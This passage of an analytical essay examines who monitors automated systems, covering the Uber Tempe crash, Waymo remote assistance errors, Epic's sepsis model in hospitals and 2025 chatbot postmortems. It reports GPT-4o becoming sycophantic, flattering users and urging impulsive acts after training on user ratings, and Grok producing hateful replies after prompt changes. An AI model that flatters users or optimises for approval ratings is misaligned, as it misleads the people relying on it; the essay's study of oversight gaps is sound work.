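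By her definition, the case depends on how much control Vasquez had. By the test in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Vasquez needed authority, information, tools and time. She could take over without permission by touching the wheel or the brake, and she would have had two to four seconds to do it. She could not see that the software kept reclassifying Herzberg, but she did not need that information to see Herzberg crossing a lit road.

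The safety driver's duty was also clear, since Uber had trained her for three weeks and prohibited phones. She told investigators that her personal phone was in her purse and that she was looking at the tablet, but the records contradict her on both points. Her fellow operators were unsympathetic. When Wired asked Beltran whether his photograph was only a degree or two less serious than what she did, he said "no" five times.

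So on the immediate cause of the crash, Vasquez does not fit the definition well. She had real control and neglected to use it.

The case is much closer to what Elish describes when it comes to who answered for the crash. Vasquez had no say over the second operator, the delay before braking or the Volvo's own emergency system. A different decision about any one of these might have saved Herzberg, and the evidence for the Volvo system is about as good as the evidence for an attentive driver. Yet only Vasquez faced a criminal charge. This doesn't prove unfairness, since one person's act is generally easier to deal with under criminal law than a series of corporate decisions, and no jury ever heard the evidence. But prosecutors never explained publicly, at least not in Polk's letter, why Uber's decisions fell short of a crime.

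The crash also set back Uber's testing program. Arizona's governor suspended the company's tests within eight days, and Uber laid off its Tempe staff, nearly 300 people, in May. It then changed many of the conditions that had left one operator responsible for everything. When testing resumed that December, each car had two operators, the Volvo's emergency braking stayed on, and Uber's software no longer delayed its own emergency braking. A new cabin camera sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. Even if Vasquez absorbed most of the legal blame, Uber still learned what else had been at fault.

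### Remote assistance

By 2026, many self-driving cars carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. When the software can't interpret a scene, it can send a question to a person in an office elsewhere, who may deal with many cars in a shift. In this arrangement, called *remote assistance*, the person gives the car information or advice but does not drive it. Waymo, Google's sister company, runs such a service.

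| Duty | Uber test car, 2018 | Waymo car, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Watching the road | The operator, alongside the software | The software |
| Noticing that the software is in difficulty | The operator | The software, which asks for help |
| Interpreting a confusing scene | The operator | A remote agent, if asked |
| Emergency braking | The operator, if the software could not avoid the crash | The software |
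| Calling for help after a crash | The operator | A remote agent |

The last row is based on what happened after two crashes. After the Tempe crash, Vasquez pulled over and called 911. When a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries, an agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

This arrangement avoids much of the problem of automation complacency because nobody has to watch a road where nothing happens. But it depends on the software requesting help at the right moment and the agent answering correctly.

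On 12 January 2026, a remote assistance agent gave a Waymo car the wrong answer about a school bus in Austin, Texas, according to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out, and Texas law required traffic to stop. The Waymo car, which was empty and coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop, and it asked remote assistance, "is this a school bus with active signals?" Four cars with human drivers went past the bus before the agent, who was in a Michigan town, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt.

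In Tempe, Uber relied on a human to correct the software, whereas here the car had correctly stopped and a human overrode it by giving it false information. People could easily make the agent the next moral crumple zone. The agent was more than a thousand miles away but was still the nearest human in the chain of decisions, and that kind of nearness probably matters more for blame than physical distance.

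Whether that would be fair depends on facts the NTSB did not give in March: what the agent could see of the bus, how long the agent had to answer, and how many other cars were waiting. Vasquez could have seen Herzberg by looking up, but an agent with a poor view of a stop arm may have had no easy way to get a better one. Waymo also decides what happens after an agent answers, and could require a second opinion before a car that has stopped for a possible school bus moves off. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause, and its full report was due one to two years after the investigation opened. School Bus Fleet, a trade magazine, reports that a separate Senate investigation has raised concerns about how companies use remote agents.

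Remote assistance also doesn't catch errors when the software assigns high confidence to a wrong decision, because the car then doesn't request help. Austin's school district had reported that Waymo cars illegally passed its buses at least 19 times, and in December 2025, about a month before the agent's mistake, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software update. The NTSB has not said in how many of the earlier cases the car requested help. Another Waymo car passed a stopped Austin bus on 25 March 2026, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

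Outsiders did much of the watching that brought these cases to light. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* records that the agency opened its inquiry in October 2025 after a media report of a Waymo car passing a bus in Atlanta. The Austin bus had cameras that film vehicles passing its stop arms. Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* raises the possibility that Waymo either missed the violations or did not act on them until they became public. If Waymo missed them, the school district was catching violations that the company did not, and it had no way to stop the cars beyond reporting them.

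## Hospital prediction tools with no settled monitor

A hospital that runs an AI prediction tool may have nobody checking whether it works, even though the hospital can usually switch it off. Austin's school district had the opposite problem with Waymo's cars, which it could see passing its buses but couldn't stop. Most American hospitals now run AI prediction tools. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analysed a 2025 survey of 2,203 hospitals and found that 69 percent used *predictive AI*, which estimates how likely something is to happen to a patient.

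### How a prediction tool reaches the ward

Of the hospitals using predictive AI in 2025, 74 percent had tools from the company that supplies their patient records software. Epic Systems, the market leader, trains its models on data from a small number of hospitals and then offers the models to its customers, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026). A hospital can use a model as it comes or first adjust it on its own patients' data.

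Several groups are then involved with the tool. For a tool that predicts *sepsis*, a severe reaction to infection that damages organs, the vendor designs the model, and the hospital's IT department connects it to the records and keeps it running. A data team may test it on past patients and suggest what score should trigger an alert, and a committee may decide whether to adopt the tool. Nurses and doctors on the ward receive the alerts.

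Ward staff know their patients, but each sees only a few of the tool's mistakes. One interviewee in Owens and colleagues' study imagined a tool that works badly for middle-aged Muslim women. A nurse might notice the problem with one patient, and a different nurse might notice it with another patient months later, but each may take it for a one-off. Somebody would have to collect these observations before anyone could see a pattern.

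### The Epic sepsis model

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals installed it. The model gave each patient a score from 0 to 100 and updated it every 15 minutes. Epic had built it from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

Epic reported an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUROC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5.

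In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test based on 38,455 stays at their own hospital in 2018 and 2019. They found an AUROC of 0.63. In the table, a score of 6 or more counts as an alert.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

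The model missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and about seven of every eight alerts were false. Doctors were already treating most of the 843 sepsis patients it correctly flagged, and only 183 of them had not received antibiotics in time. The model therefore flagged about 38 hospital stays for each patient whose treatment it might have sped up.

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh attributed the gap between the two AUROC figures to how each side defined sepsis and its timing. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so it could score well by spotting patients whose doctors had already recognised the problem. Singh did not call Epic's analysis wrong,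 which is generous, since hospitals buy a warning tool to find sepsis their doctors haven't yet recognised.

Epic replied that a higher alert threshold would suit physicians and nurses, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but the model would miss even more than the two-thirds of cases it already missed. The AUROC would stay at 0.63 because it doesn't depend on the threshold.

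Epic's customers had been using the model for about three years by then. Singh, who found the shortfall, worked at one of them. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*, his hospital had asked him to chair its committee on machine learning. So someone at Michigan had the data and skill to check the model, and at least part of the duty to do so. Hospitals without such a person could read the result in a journal, but they couldn't learn from it how the model was performing on their own wards.

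Results elsewhere varied widely. Patel and colleagues pooled three studies covering 11 sites and found an average AUROC of 0.65, with a range of 0.54 to 0.72 across hospitals. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Vendor figures are sometimes accurate, though. Epic's tool for predicting which patients will deteriorate scored 0.79 in independent tests, almost exactly what Epic had reported. A hospital can't tell whether a vendor's figure is accurate without testing the tool.

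### How a tool gets worse after installation

Nobody measured the sepsis model's performance at the Michigan hospital when it was first used there, so the Michigan result doesn't show that it declined. The model may never have worked well there. But a tool that works when it is installed can also deteriorate.

A prediction model learns which facts in past records tended to come before an outcome. If those facts later mean something different, the model still uses them in the old way, a problem known as *dataset shift* or drift. *For Ethical Use of AI in Medicine, Don't Overlook Maintenance and Repair*, a Hastings Center essay by Owens, traces it to changes in technology, the population or behaviour, such as when a new payment rule alters what doctors do.

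Suppose a model has learned to treat an order for a certain blood test as a bad sign, because doctors order it only for patients who worry them. If the hospital starts giving the test to everyone with a fever, the order no longer distinguishes sicker patients, and the model raises too many alarms. Or suppose the hospital changes its diagnosis codes and the model doesn't recognise the new ones. The model still produces a score for every patient, so the IT staff see nothing wrong.

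A change in the patients can make alerts less useful even if the model is as good as ever at detecting the disease. Let p be the share of patients who have sepsis, s the share of them that the model catches, and f the share of other patients it wrongly flags. The proportion of alerts that are correct is then

s × p / [s × p + f × (1 − p)]

At Michigan, the sepsis tool raised alerts in 33 percent of stays with sepsis and 17 percent of stays without it. Sepsis occurred in 6.6 percent of stays, so about 12 percent of alerts were correct. If the hospital opened a large wing for routine surgery and sepsis fell to 3 percent of stays, only about 6 percent of alerts would be correct, assuming the two alert rates stayed the same.

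COVID-19 changed the mix of patients in hospitals within weeks. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the Epic model's alerts across four health systems. Three weeks before the first COVID case, 9 percent of patients set off an alert on a given day, and three weeks after it 21 percent did. Hospitals had cancelled planned surgery and had 35 percent fewer patients, yet total alerts rose by 43 percent. The remaining patients were sicker and the study didn't measure accuracy, so many of the extra alerts may have been right.

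Nurses at Michigan reported that the tool was alerting too much, and the university paused its alerts in April 2020, within about a month of the first COVID patient. The nurses could reach someone able to act, but they noticed the problem because the alerts were a nuisance. If a tool instead began missing more patients than it used to, nurses would have no such nuisance to report.

There is less evidence of slow decline over years. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* cites an analysis by the news site STAT in which the predictive value of Epic's sepsis model dropped significantly over time. Hospitals have to measure the same tool repeatedly to find such a decline, and the interviews described below suggest that few do so systematically.

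### The second version

Epic released a new sepsis model in 2022. It trains on each hospital's own patients and uses a clinical definition of sepsis instead of billing codes, as *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes. *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2022) reports that Epic said it had begun the work in February 2021, before the Michigan study came out, which would mean the study did not prompt it.

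The new model is better than the old one. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems while the old version ran silently alongside. Its AUROCs were 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version. False alarms are still common, because with the threshold set to catch 60 percent of cases, only 13 to 26 percent of flagged patients had sepsis.

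That threshold was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. Michigan would have missed more cases with Emory's threshold, so someone at each hospital has to set up even a good model. The accuracy figures leave out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, because the model can't score them reliably. These patients made up 30 percent of Michigan's sepsis cases, so a threshold that catches 60 percent of the rest catches only about 42 percent of the total.

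The tool also affects the data that hospitals use to check it. The study counted a patient as having a suspected infection if staff ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert may prompt staff to order both, which would make the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues think this effect was small, because sepsis rates didn't change when the hospitals started using the new model.

By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still ran the old one. Some of those still running the old version may have tested it and found it good enough, since it scored 0.84 at one of the four sites. For the others, publishing the fault was not enough to retire the model. Each customer has to decide to replace it, which requires someone who knows about the fault and has the authority to act.

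### Who hospitals say is accountable

The best figures on accountability come from the US health department. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2024 survey that 2,253 hospitals answered, 51 percent of those invited. The 1,587 hospitals that used predictive AI said who was accountable for evaluating it and could choose more than one answer.

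| Accountable for evaluating predictive AI | Share of hospitals |
|---|---|
| A committee or task force for predictive AI | 66% |
| Heads of divisions or departments | 60% |
| A committee for clinical decision support | 56% |
| A senior executive, such as the director of technology | 55% |
| IT staff | 41% |
| None of these | 3% |

Most of the hospitals (74 percent) named more than one group, and 38 percent named four or five. The Berlin experiments on shared monitoring suggest that this could lead each group to do less. But the groups may have separate jobs, and Chang and colleagues compare the arrangement to banks, where front-line staff, risk managers and auditors each check models at a different stage. The survey didn't cover what each group did, so its results don't show whether the work was sensibly divided or muddled. The same data could probably show whether hospitals that named four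 or five groups monitored more of their tools than those that named one.

The list of answers also left out the vendor and the nurses and doctors who receive the alerts. Naming an accountable group did not show that anyone in it was looking at the tools or could turn them off.

Seventy-nine percent of hospitals had evaluated or monitored at least some of their tools after installation, and 58 percent had done so for most or all of them. The latter figure was 62 percent for hospitals that belonged to a larger system and 38 percent for independent ones. Eighty-two percent of hospitals had checked at least some tools for accuracy on their own patients and 74 percent had checked for bias, though these checks could have taken place before installation.

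Another 18 percent said they didn't know whether anyone had checked the tools after installation. This seems more worrying than the 74 percent, because the survey had asked for the person who knew most about the hospital's health IT, typically the chief information officer. If that person doesn't know, either no one is monitoring the tools or the results aren't reaching someone with the power to act on them.

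These are still the latest national figures on accountability, because Richwine and colleagues report nothing on it from the 2025 survey. Meanwhile, more hospitals have records software with built-in generative AI, which writes text such as visit notes and messages to patients. The share rose from 32 percent in 2024 to 61 percent in 2025.

### Agreement about blame, disagreement about monitoring

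Interviews in *The 'Wild West' of Medicine* (Ganesh, Schiff and Anderson, 2025) help explain why nobody is clearly responsible for monitoring. The 22 interviewees were mostly radiology staff in the United States and Britain. Nearly all agreed that the clinician who uses an AI tool has final responsibility for the patient, but they disagreed about who should check the tool's performance over time. Some wanted each department to do it, and others wanted a central body such as the National Health Service. One British scientist saw little point in planning the monitoring until somebody had settled whose job it was. An American radiologist said their hospital lacked the resources for monitoring and trusted vendors to report on their own products.

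*Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*, a British study from 2025, also found that most participants placed final responsibility with clinicians, though many wondered how much of it developers and hospitals should share. These views leave clinicians answering for a tool whose overall accuracy they can't measure from the bedside, whereas Vasquez could have watched the road. Ganesh and colleagues warn that this could put clinicians in a moral crumple zone, which seems a fair concern.

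Most of the radiologists whom Chow and colleagues interviewed wanted vendors and hospitals to do the monitoring together, and one objected to letting vendors "mark their own homework". Two thought it would be fair to compensate hospitals for their feedback, since their radiologists would spend time improving a private company's product. In *A qualitative interview study investigating patient, health professional, and developer perspectives* (2026), health professionals and developers mostly held that no single person or organisation could be responsible. Patients were more concerned with who would help them if a prediction was wrong, which sharing responsibility doesn't settle unless the parties also agree whom the patient should call.

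Owens and colleagues use "responsibility vacuum" to describe when many professions help to run AI tools but none claims the upkeep. Their interviewees ruled out one candidate after another. A computer scientist thought the job did not belong to machine learning researchers, who already had too many duties. Hospital IT teams also seemed wrong for it because they were overwhelmed by their old software. The scientist concluded that no existing role was a natural fit and that hospitals might need to create a well-paid new one.

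None of the 21 people described a structured and well-funded plan for maintaining AI, while 79 percent of hospitals in the survey reported some monitoring. Both can be true. A medical informatics chief at a large academic centre said that about five years earlier nobody there had monitored anything, and that the hospital had begun by checking each tool at least once a year. A hospital with that arrangement could truthfully report some monitoring, even though a tool could be wrong for most of a year between checks.

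Owens and colleagues suggest that hospitals may also prefer not to monitor their tools, because courts and regulators don't always hold an institution liable for harm it never knew about. They call this strategic ignorance. The interviews they quote clearly show that people know about the risks and press ahead for fear of being "left behind". The interviews offer less support for the idea that hospitals avoid monitoring to escape liability, and a shortage of time and money could also explain the lack of monitoring.

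These samples are small and consist of people already interested in the subject. Of the 21 participants in the Owens study, ten were clinical informaticists and only three were primarily clinicians. Nearly all of the Americans in the radiology study worked at academic medical centres. These centres have more money and expertise than most hospitals, so ordinary hospitals may well be doing less monitoring.

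### Volunteers who fill the gap

Some people monitor these tools anyway. One informaticist in the Owens study described a team that tracks whether a model's predictions are drifting, allows for regular patterns such as the difference between Mondays and Fridays, and retrains the model when it moves outside set limits. In radiology, Ganesh and colleagues found staff who had set up AI committees on their own initiative, often without pay. Some hospitals rely on medical students and residents to test their tools.

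Some of these committees can refuse a tool, while others can only ask for better paperwork. A member of one worried that staff would go around a committee that refused too often. A British participant said that once everyone has struggled through the approval, monitoring after installation becomes "an afterthought".

Volunteers also leave. An informaticist told Owens and colleagues that keeping people was the hardest part, because the hospital could afford only junior engineers, who left for better-paid jobs once they had learned the systems. The furniture shop lost its Friday reviews the same way.

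In these interviews, monitoring often went to people who were willing and had the right skills, such as medical physicists who felt that their hospitals had overlooked them. Responsibility for the patient's outcome fell on the person nearest the tool. This counts somewhat against the responsibility drift hypothesis, under which the monitoring should also have moved to those nearest the tool, the nurses and doctors on the ward. However, the researchers recruited people with experience of AI governance, so they were likely to meet many who had volunteered to do the monitoring.

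### Ways to assign the job

One of Owens's interviewees wanted to copy the rules for hospital laboratories. US regulations require each laboratory to check that an approved test works locally and to appoint a director, who can delegate the work but remains the single point of contact. Similar rules for AI would fix the problem of having four or five accountable groups. Nobody has tested them, though, and they might not ensure that anyone watches the software. In the same study, a hospital's laboratory software produced wrong results for six months, even though the hospital may have had a laboratory director.

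In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and hospital group, published guidance on using AI. It asks hospitals to set up a formal structure for governing AI and to keep monitoring the quality of their tools after installation. The guidance is voluntary and based on expert opinion rather than on trials like those of I-PASS. It leaves each hospital to decide who does the monitoring, which the people in these interviews could not agree on.

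Utah ties human review of an AI prescriber to the number of patients treated. In a pilot that began in October 2026, an AI from the company Nolla Health can prescribe acne treatments from a short list without a doctor's visit, Becker's Hospital Review reported that month in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions after it makes them up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

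This is a sensible way to catch common faults early, but it can miss rare ones. A fault that affects one patient in 200 has a 39 percent chance of appearing among the first 100 patients and a 92 percent chance among the first 500. Most of those patients would already have the prescription when the physician saw it. After that, a weekly sample of 20 patients would include an affected one in only about one week in ten.

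Counting patients also works best if the tool stays the same. If the developer updated the model after the 500th patient, the close checks on the old version would be weak evidence about the new one, and someone would have to decide whether to restart the count. A schedule of prescription reviews also doesn't settle who hears from a patient whose skin reacts badly a month later. These patients would never have seen a doctor, so they couldn't go back to the one who wrote the prescription, as an ordinary acne patient would.

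## Chatbot faults that users noticed before the companies did

Unlike a hospital, which shares the job of checking a prediction tool with the vendor that built it, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each run the chatbot they build. Each can study its model's behavior across a huge number of conversations and withdraw a bad version without asking anyone else. Yet in 2025 each had a serious fault that its own checks missed and its users complained about. Each then published what software engineers call a *postmortem*, an account of what went wrong. These accounts are fairly frank, but a company describing its own mistake also chooses what to leave out.

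### GPT-4o starts to flatter

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an updated version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model *sycophantic*, meaning its responses were too focused on pleasing users. It flattered them, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

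OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the company ran before the release. Automated tests covered areas such as mathematics, coding and chat. Safety tests mostly covered harm that a malicious user could do with the model. In an A/B test, a small number of ordinary users tried the new version while OpenAI tracked their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and how they used it. Experienced staff also talked to the model to see how it felt to use, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check".

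None of these checks specifically measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage it. Researchers at the company were working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but OpenAI had not made their work part of the release process. Some staff who talked to the model said it felt slightly off, but they had no score to back this up. The automated tests and user ratings looked good, and OpenAI released the update. It later called this the wrong decision but wrote only that "we" made it, so outsiders can't tell who had the authority to hold the update back.

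The ratings were a particularly weak check. OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training as a reward, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. A model that learns to flatter users can therefore do well in both training and the A/B test.

OpenAI finished the release on Friday and watched usage and feedback over the weekend. 9to5Mac's *OpenAI hits rewind on a ChatGPT feature after users notice strange behavior* claims that virtually all users complained. That is surely an exaggeration, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged the problem two days after the release. Late on Sunday the company changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a chatbot receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Some users had the flattering version for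 about five days, and OpenAI spent roughly the first three working out that something was wrong.

OpenAI doesn't say whether the people watching that weekend knew about the testers' doubts. The company could easily have written a contingency plan, like the ones doctors use in I-PASS, to restore the old version if users complained about the tone.

### Three faults in Claude at once

Anthropic's faults were in the servers and software that run its model, Claude, for customers, not in the model's training. The dates and effects below come from Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025).

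| Fault | Began | Effect | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | Worse answers from the Sonnet 4 model | 4 September, and everywhere by 18 September |
| Some servers had the wrong settings | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and errors in code | 2 September |
| New code triggered a hidden bug in the software that prepares programs for Google's chips | 25 August | The model sometimes discarded the likeliest next word | 4 to 12 September, depending on the model |

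At first only 0.8 percent of requests to Anthropic's Sonnet 4 went to the wrong servers. On 29 August the company made a routine change to how it distributed work among its servers, and two days later the figure reached 16 percent in the worst hour. Complaints jumped on the day of the change, but Anthropic had no good way to match complaints with recent changes, and nobody initially connected the two.

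The complaints were confusing because the fault affected users unevenly. Once a request had gone to a wrong server, the user's later messages tended to go there too, so one person could have repeated problems while a colleague noticed nothing. About 30 percent of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to a wrong server. Users had also already been complaining that summer. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that Todd Underwood, Anthropic's head of reliability, said there had been other capacity and reliability problems through much of July and August.

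Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the company opened a formal incident in the first week of September, about four weeks after the first fault began. In the log, Anthropic thanks users for detailed reports that helped identify and isolate the bugs.

In December 2024 engineers had added a workaround for a problem related to the hidden bug. They removed it in August 2025 because they thought they had fixed the cause, but the workaround had also been masking the deeper bug. Nobody knew this, so a better handover would not have helped, though it would have on Piper Alpha.

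InfoQ quotes a commenter, Mike Hearn, who criticised Anthropic for apparently lacking unit tests, which check one small piece of code at a time. A test of whether the code kept the most likely word would have been more direct than a general measure of quality. But it might still have passed, because the bug came and went depending on which other operations ran nearby and even on whether engineers had switched on debugging tools.

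### Grok and the promise of a monitoring team

At about 3:15 a.m. on Wednesday 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of Grok, the xAI chatbot that replies to posts on the social network X. Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Nukta reports that users noticed that day. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the replies stopped within a few hours, while Newsday says only that they appeared to have stopped by Thursday. Late on Thursday, after ignoring reporters for more than a day, xAI said the change was unauthorised and had bypassed its review process.

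This failure was different in kind from the other two. xAI reviewed changes to the prompt, but one person was able to bypass the review and alter what Grok told everyone. The company did not say who that person was or how they did it.

VentureBeat reprints xAI's promises to publish Grok's system prompts so that the public could comment on every change, to prevent employees from editing the prompts without review, and to set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems had missed.

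Less than two months later, at about 11 p.m. on 7 July, an update restored some old instructions, including one that told Grok not to be afraid of offending people. Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The update stayed live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot on X, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

In a statement quoted by CBS News, xAI credited "the millions of users on X" with helping it find problems quickly. It also said it saw the bad replies on the morning of 8 July and began investigating at once. It switched the replies off at about 3 p.m., sixteen hours after the update, so it had known about them for at least three hours. A monitoring team would need the power to pause Grok while others looked for the cause, but xAI had promised only a team that would respond to incidents. Publishing the prompts may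 not have helped either, because the old instructions came back through a change elsewhere in the code.

| | GPT-4o | Claude | Grok, May |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company checked | Skills, safety and user ratings | Benchmarks, safety and performance | Changes to the prompt |
| What it missed | Flattery | Small drops in quality on live servers | A change that bypassed the review |
| Who noticed | Some testers, vaguely, and then users | Users | Users, on the same day |
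| Who could undo it | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI |
| Time from start to fix | About 5 days | 8 to 44 days, depending on the fault | Between a few hours and about a day |

### Why the tests missed what users saw

A company's tests find only the faults that somebody has decided to look for. To test for flattery, a team has to write prompts that might provoke it, agree on how much is too much, and update the test as the models change. Somebody also needs the power to stop a release when the result is bad. Nobody at OpenAI was assigned this work, so none of its scores measured flattery. Users can notice flattery without planning to look for it, for example when they ask about a mediocre business plan and get absurd praise.

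Users also see far more answers than any test does. Suppose that a model normally gets 90 percent of questions right, and that Anthropic tests it on 1,000 randomly chosen ones. Chance alone gives the score a standard error of

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000) ≈ 0.95 percentage points

A fault lowers the expected score by 0.9 × f × d, where f is the share of requests it affects and d is the share of those in which it turns a right answer into a wrong one. When 0.8 percent of requests went to the wrong servers, the score would have fallen by at most 0.72 points, less than the standard error. The test would need more than 15,000 questions to clearly distinguish a fall that small from chance.

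With 16 percent of requests misrouted, the test score could have fallen by as much as 14 points, which nobody would miss. But Anthropic says Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. If only one misrouted request in ten ended in a wrong answer, the score would fall by 1.4 points, which could easily go unnoticed in a single run of the test.

The calculation also assumes that the test questions go to the same servers as customers' requests. If the test questions go to separate servers, the score doesn't change at all. Anthropic has since written more sensitive tests and promised to run them continuously on the systems that customers use.

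### Complaints without conversations

Engineers who receive a complaint usually want to see the conversation that prompted it. Anthropic says its privacy controls limit when engineers can read users' conversations with Claude, especially those not reported as feedback (quoted in Simon Willison's 2025 blog post *Anthropic*). Someone who posts online that Claude has become stupid therefore alerts the engineers to a problem without giving them the conversation they need to identify it.

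Privacy controls made the 2025 faults harder to find, because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Loosening the controls would be a poor remedy, since people tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages. Claude's feedback tools instead let users choose to send in a conversation. Software can also look for some faults without anyone reading the text. Anthropic added a check for unexpected characters to its release process after Thai and Chinese characters appeared, but such checks work only once someone knows what to look for.

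### Engineers on call

Software companies have a well-developed way of deciding who watches a live service. Engineers take turns on an *on-call rota*, often for a week at a time. Monitoring software tracks measures such as how many requests fail and how long replies take, and it sends an alert to the on-call engineer's phone when one of them passes a limit. If the engineer doesn't acknowledge the alert within a few minutes, it goes to a backup.

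In a serious incident, one engineer becomes the *incident commander*. The commander decides who does what and normally leaves the repairs to others, so that two people don't undo each other's work or each assume that the other has restarted a server. If the incident outlasts the commander's shift, the commander tells a successor that they are now in charge, and stays until the successor accepts aloud. This makes clear who is responsible, as taking over the seat does in a control room.

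Anthropic seems to notice outages quickly. On 16 June 2026, about 10 percent of requests to several Claude models began to fail at 17:23 UTC. *Elevated errors across many models* (2026), Anthropic's log of the incident, shows that the company posted a public notice six minutes later and that the errors ended after about two hours. *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) records an 80-minute outage in September, with a notice after seven minutes. The logs don't record who or what detected the errors, but the short delays suggest automatic alerts.

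At the worst point in August 2025, the share of Sonnet 4 requests sent to the wrong servers was larger than the share of requests that failed in the June outage. Software can count failed requests because they produce errors, but a misrouted request still returns an answer. An engineer on call during the GPT-4o weekend would probably have seen a healthy service with quick replies and satisfied users.

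A company could make its on-call staff responsible for the model's behaviour too. It could send the live model a fixed set of prompts every hour, score the answers for flattery, and alert someone if the score jumped. This might well have caught the GPT-4o update, but it would be less useful against a slow change. Suppose an unwanted habit becomes 10 percent more common each week, and the alert goes off only when the habit is 50 percent more common than the week before. The alert would never go off, even though the habit would nearly triple in 11 weeks. Comparing the model with a fixed version from months ago would set off the alert in the fifth week, but somebody would have to choose that version and defend it as the right standard.

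### What practitioners say they do

Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, surveyed 91 people in 11 countries who work on such systems. Seventy-seven percent said they monitor their systems in use: 47 percent with automated tools, 19 percent by hand, 9 percent by relying on user feedback and 2 percent with a mixture. Finding and fixing a fault takes one or two days for 44 percent of respondents and three days or more for about 40 percent. OpenAI's five days were ordinary by that standard, but Anthropic took a month, which was slow.

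About three-quarters of those who monitor had encountered faults in use, compared with about half of those who don't. Monitoring is unlikely to cause faults, so those who don't monitor may be missing theirs. People may also start monitoring because something has gone wrong.

The practitioners complained that false alarms lead to "alert fatigue" and that alert thresholds are hard to set. Some check generative AI by hand because they can't find suitable tools.

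The 77 percent may be too high for the industry as a whole. Naveed and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 188 practitioners in which most models in use had no monitoring. Two-thirds of their own respondents worked in teams of ten or fewer, so the results may be a poor guide to companies the size of OpenAI. The 9 percent probably understates how much companies depend on users, since OpenAI and Anthropic ran many automated tests and still needed users' complaints. The Naveed survey focused on methods and tools, so it can't show how many of these teams had a named person on duty.

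### The same problem in 2026

In March and April 2026, users complained for weeks that Claude Code had become worse, which tested the promises Anthropic had made in 2025. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes.

| Change | Made | Undone | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude thinks less by default, to save time | 4 March | 7 April | 34 |
| A bug keeps deleting Claude's earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | 15 |
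| A new instruction tells Claude to write less | 16 April | 20 April | 4 |

Anthropic made the first change deliberately. Its tests had shown slightly worse results but much shorter waits, and the company thought users would accept that tradeoff. It had misjudged what they wanted, which it could learn only from them.

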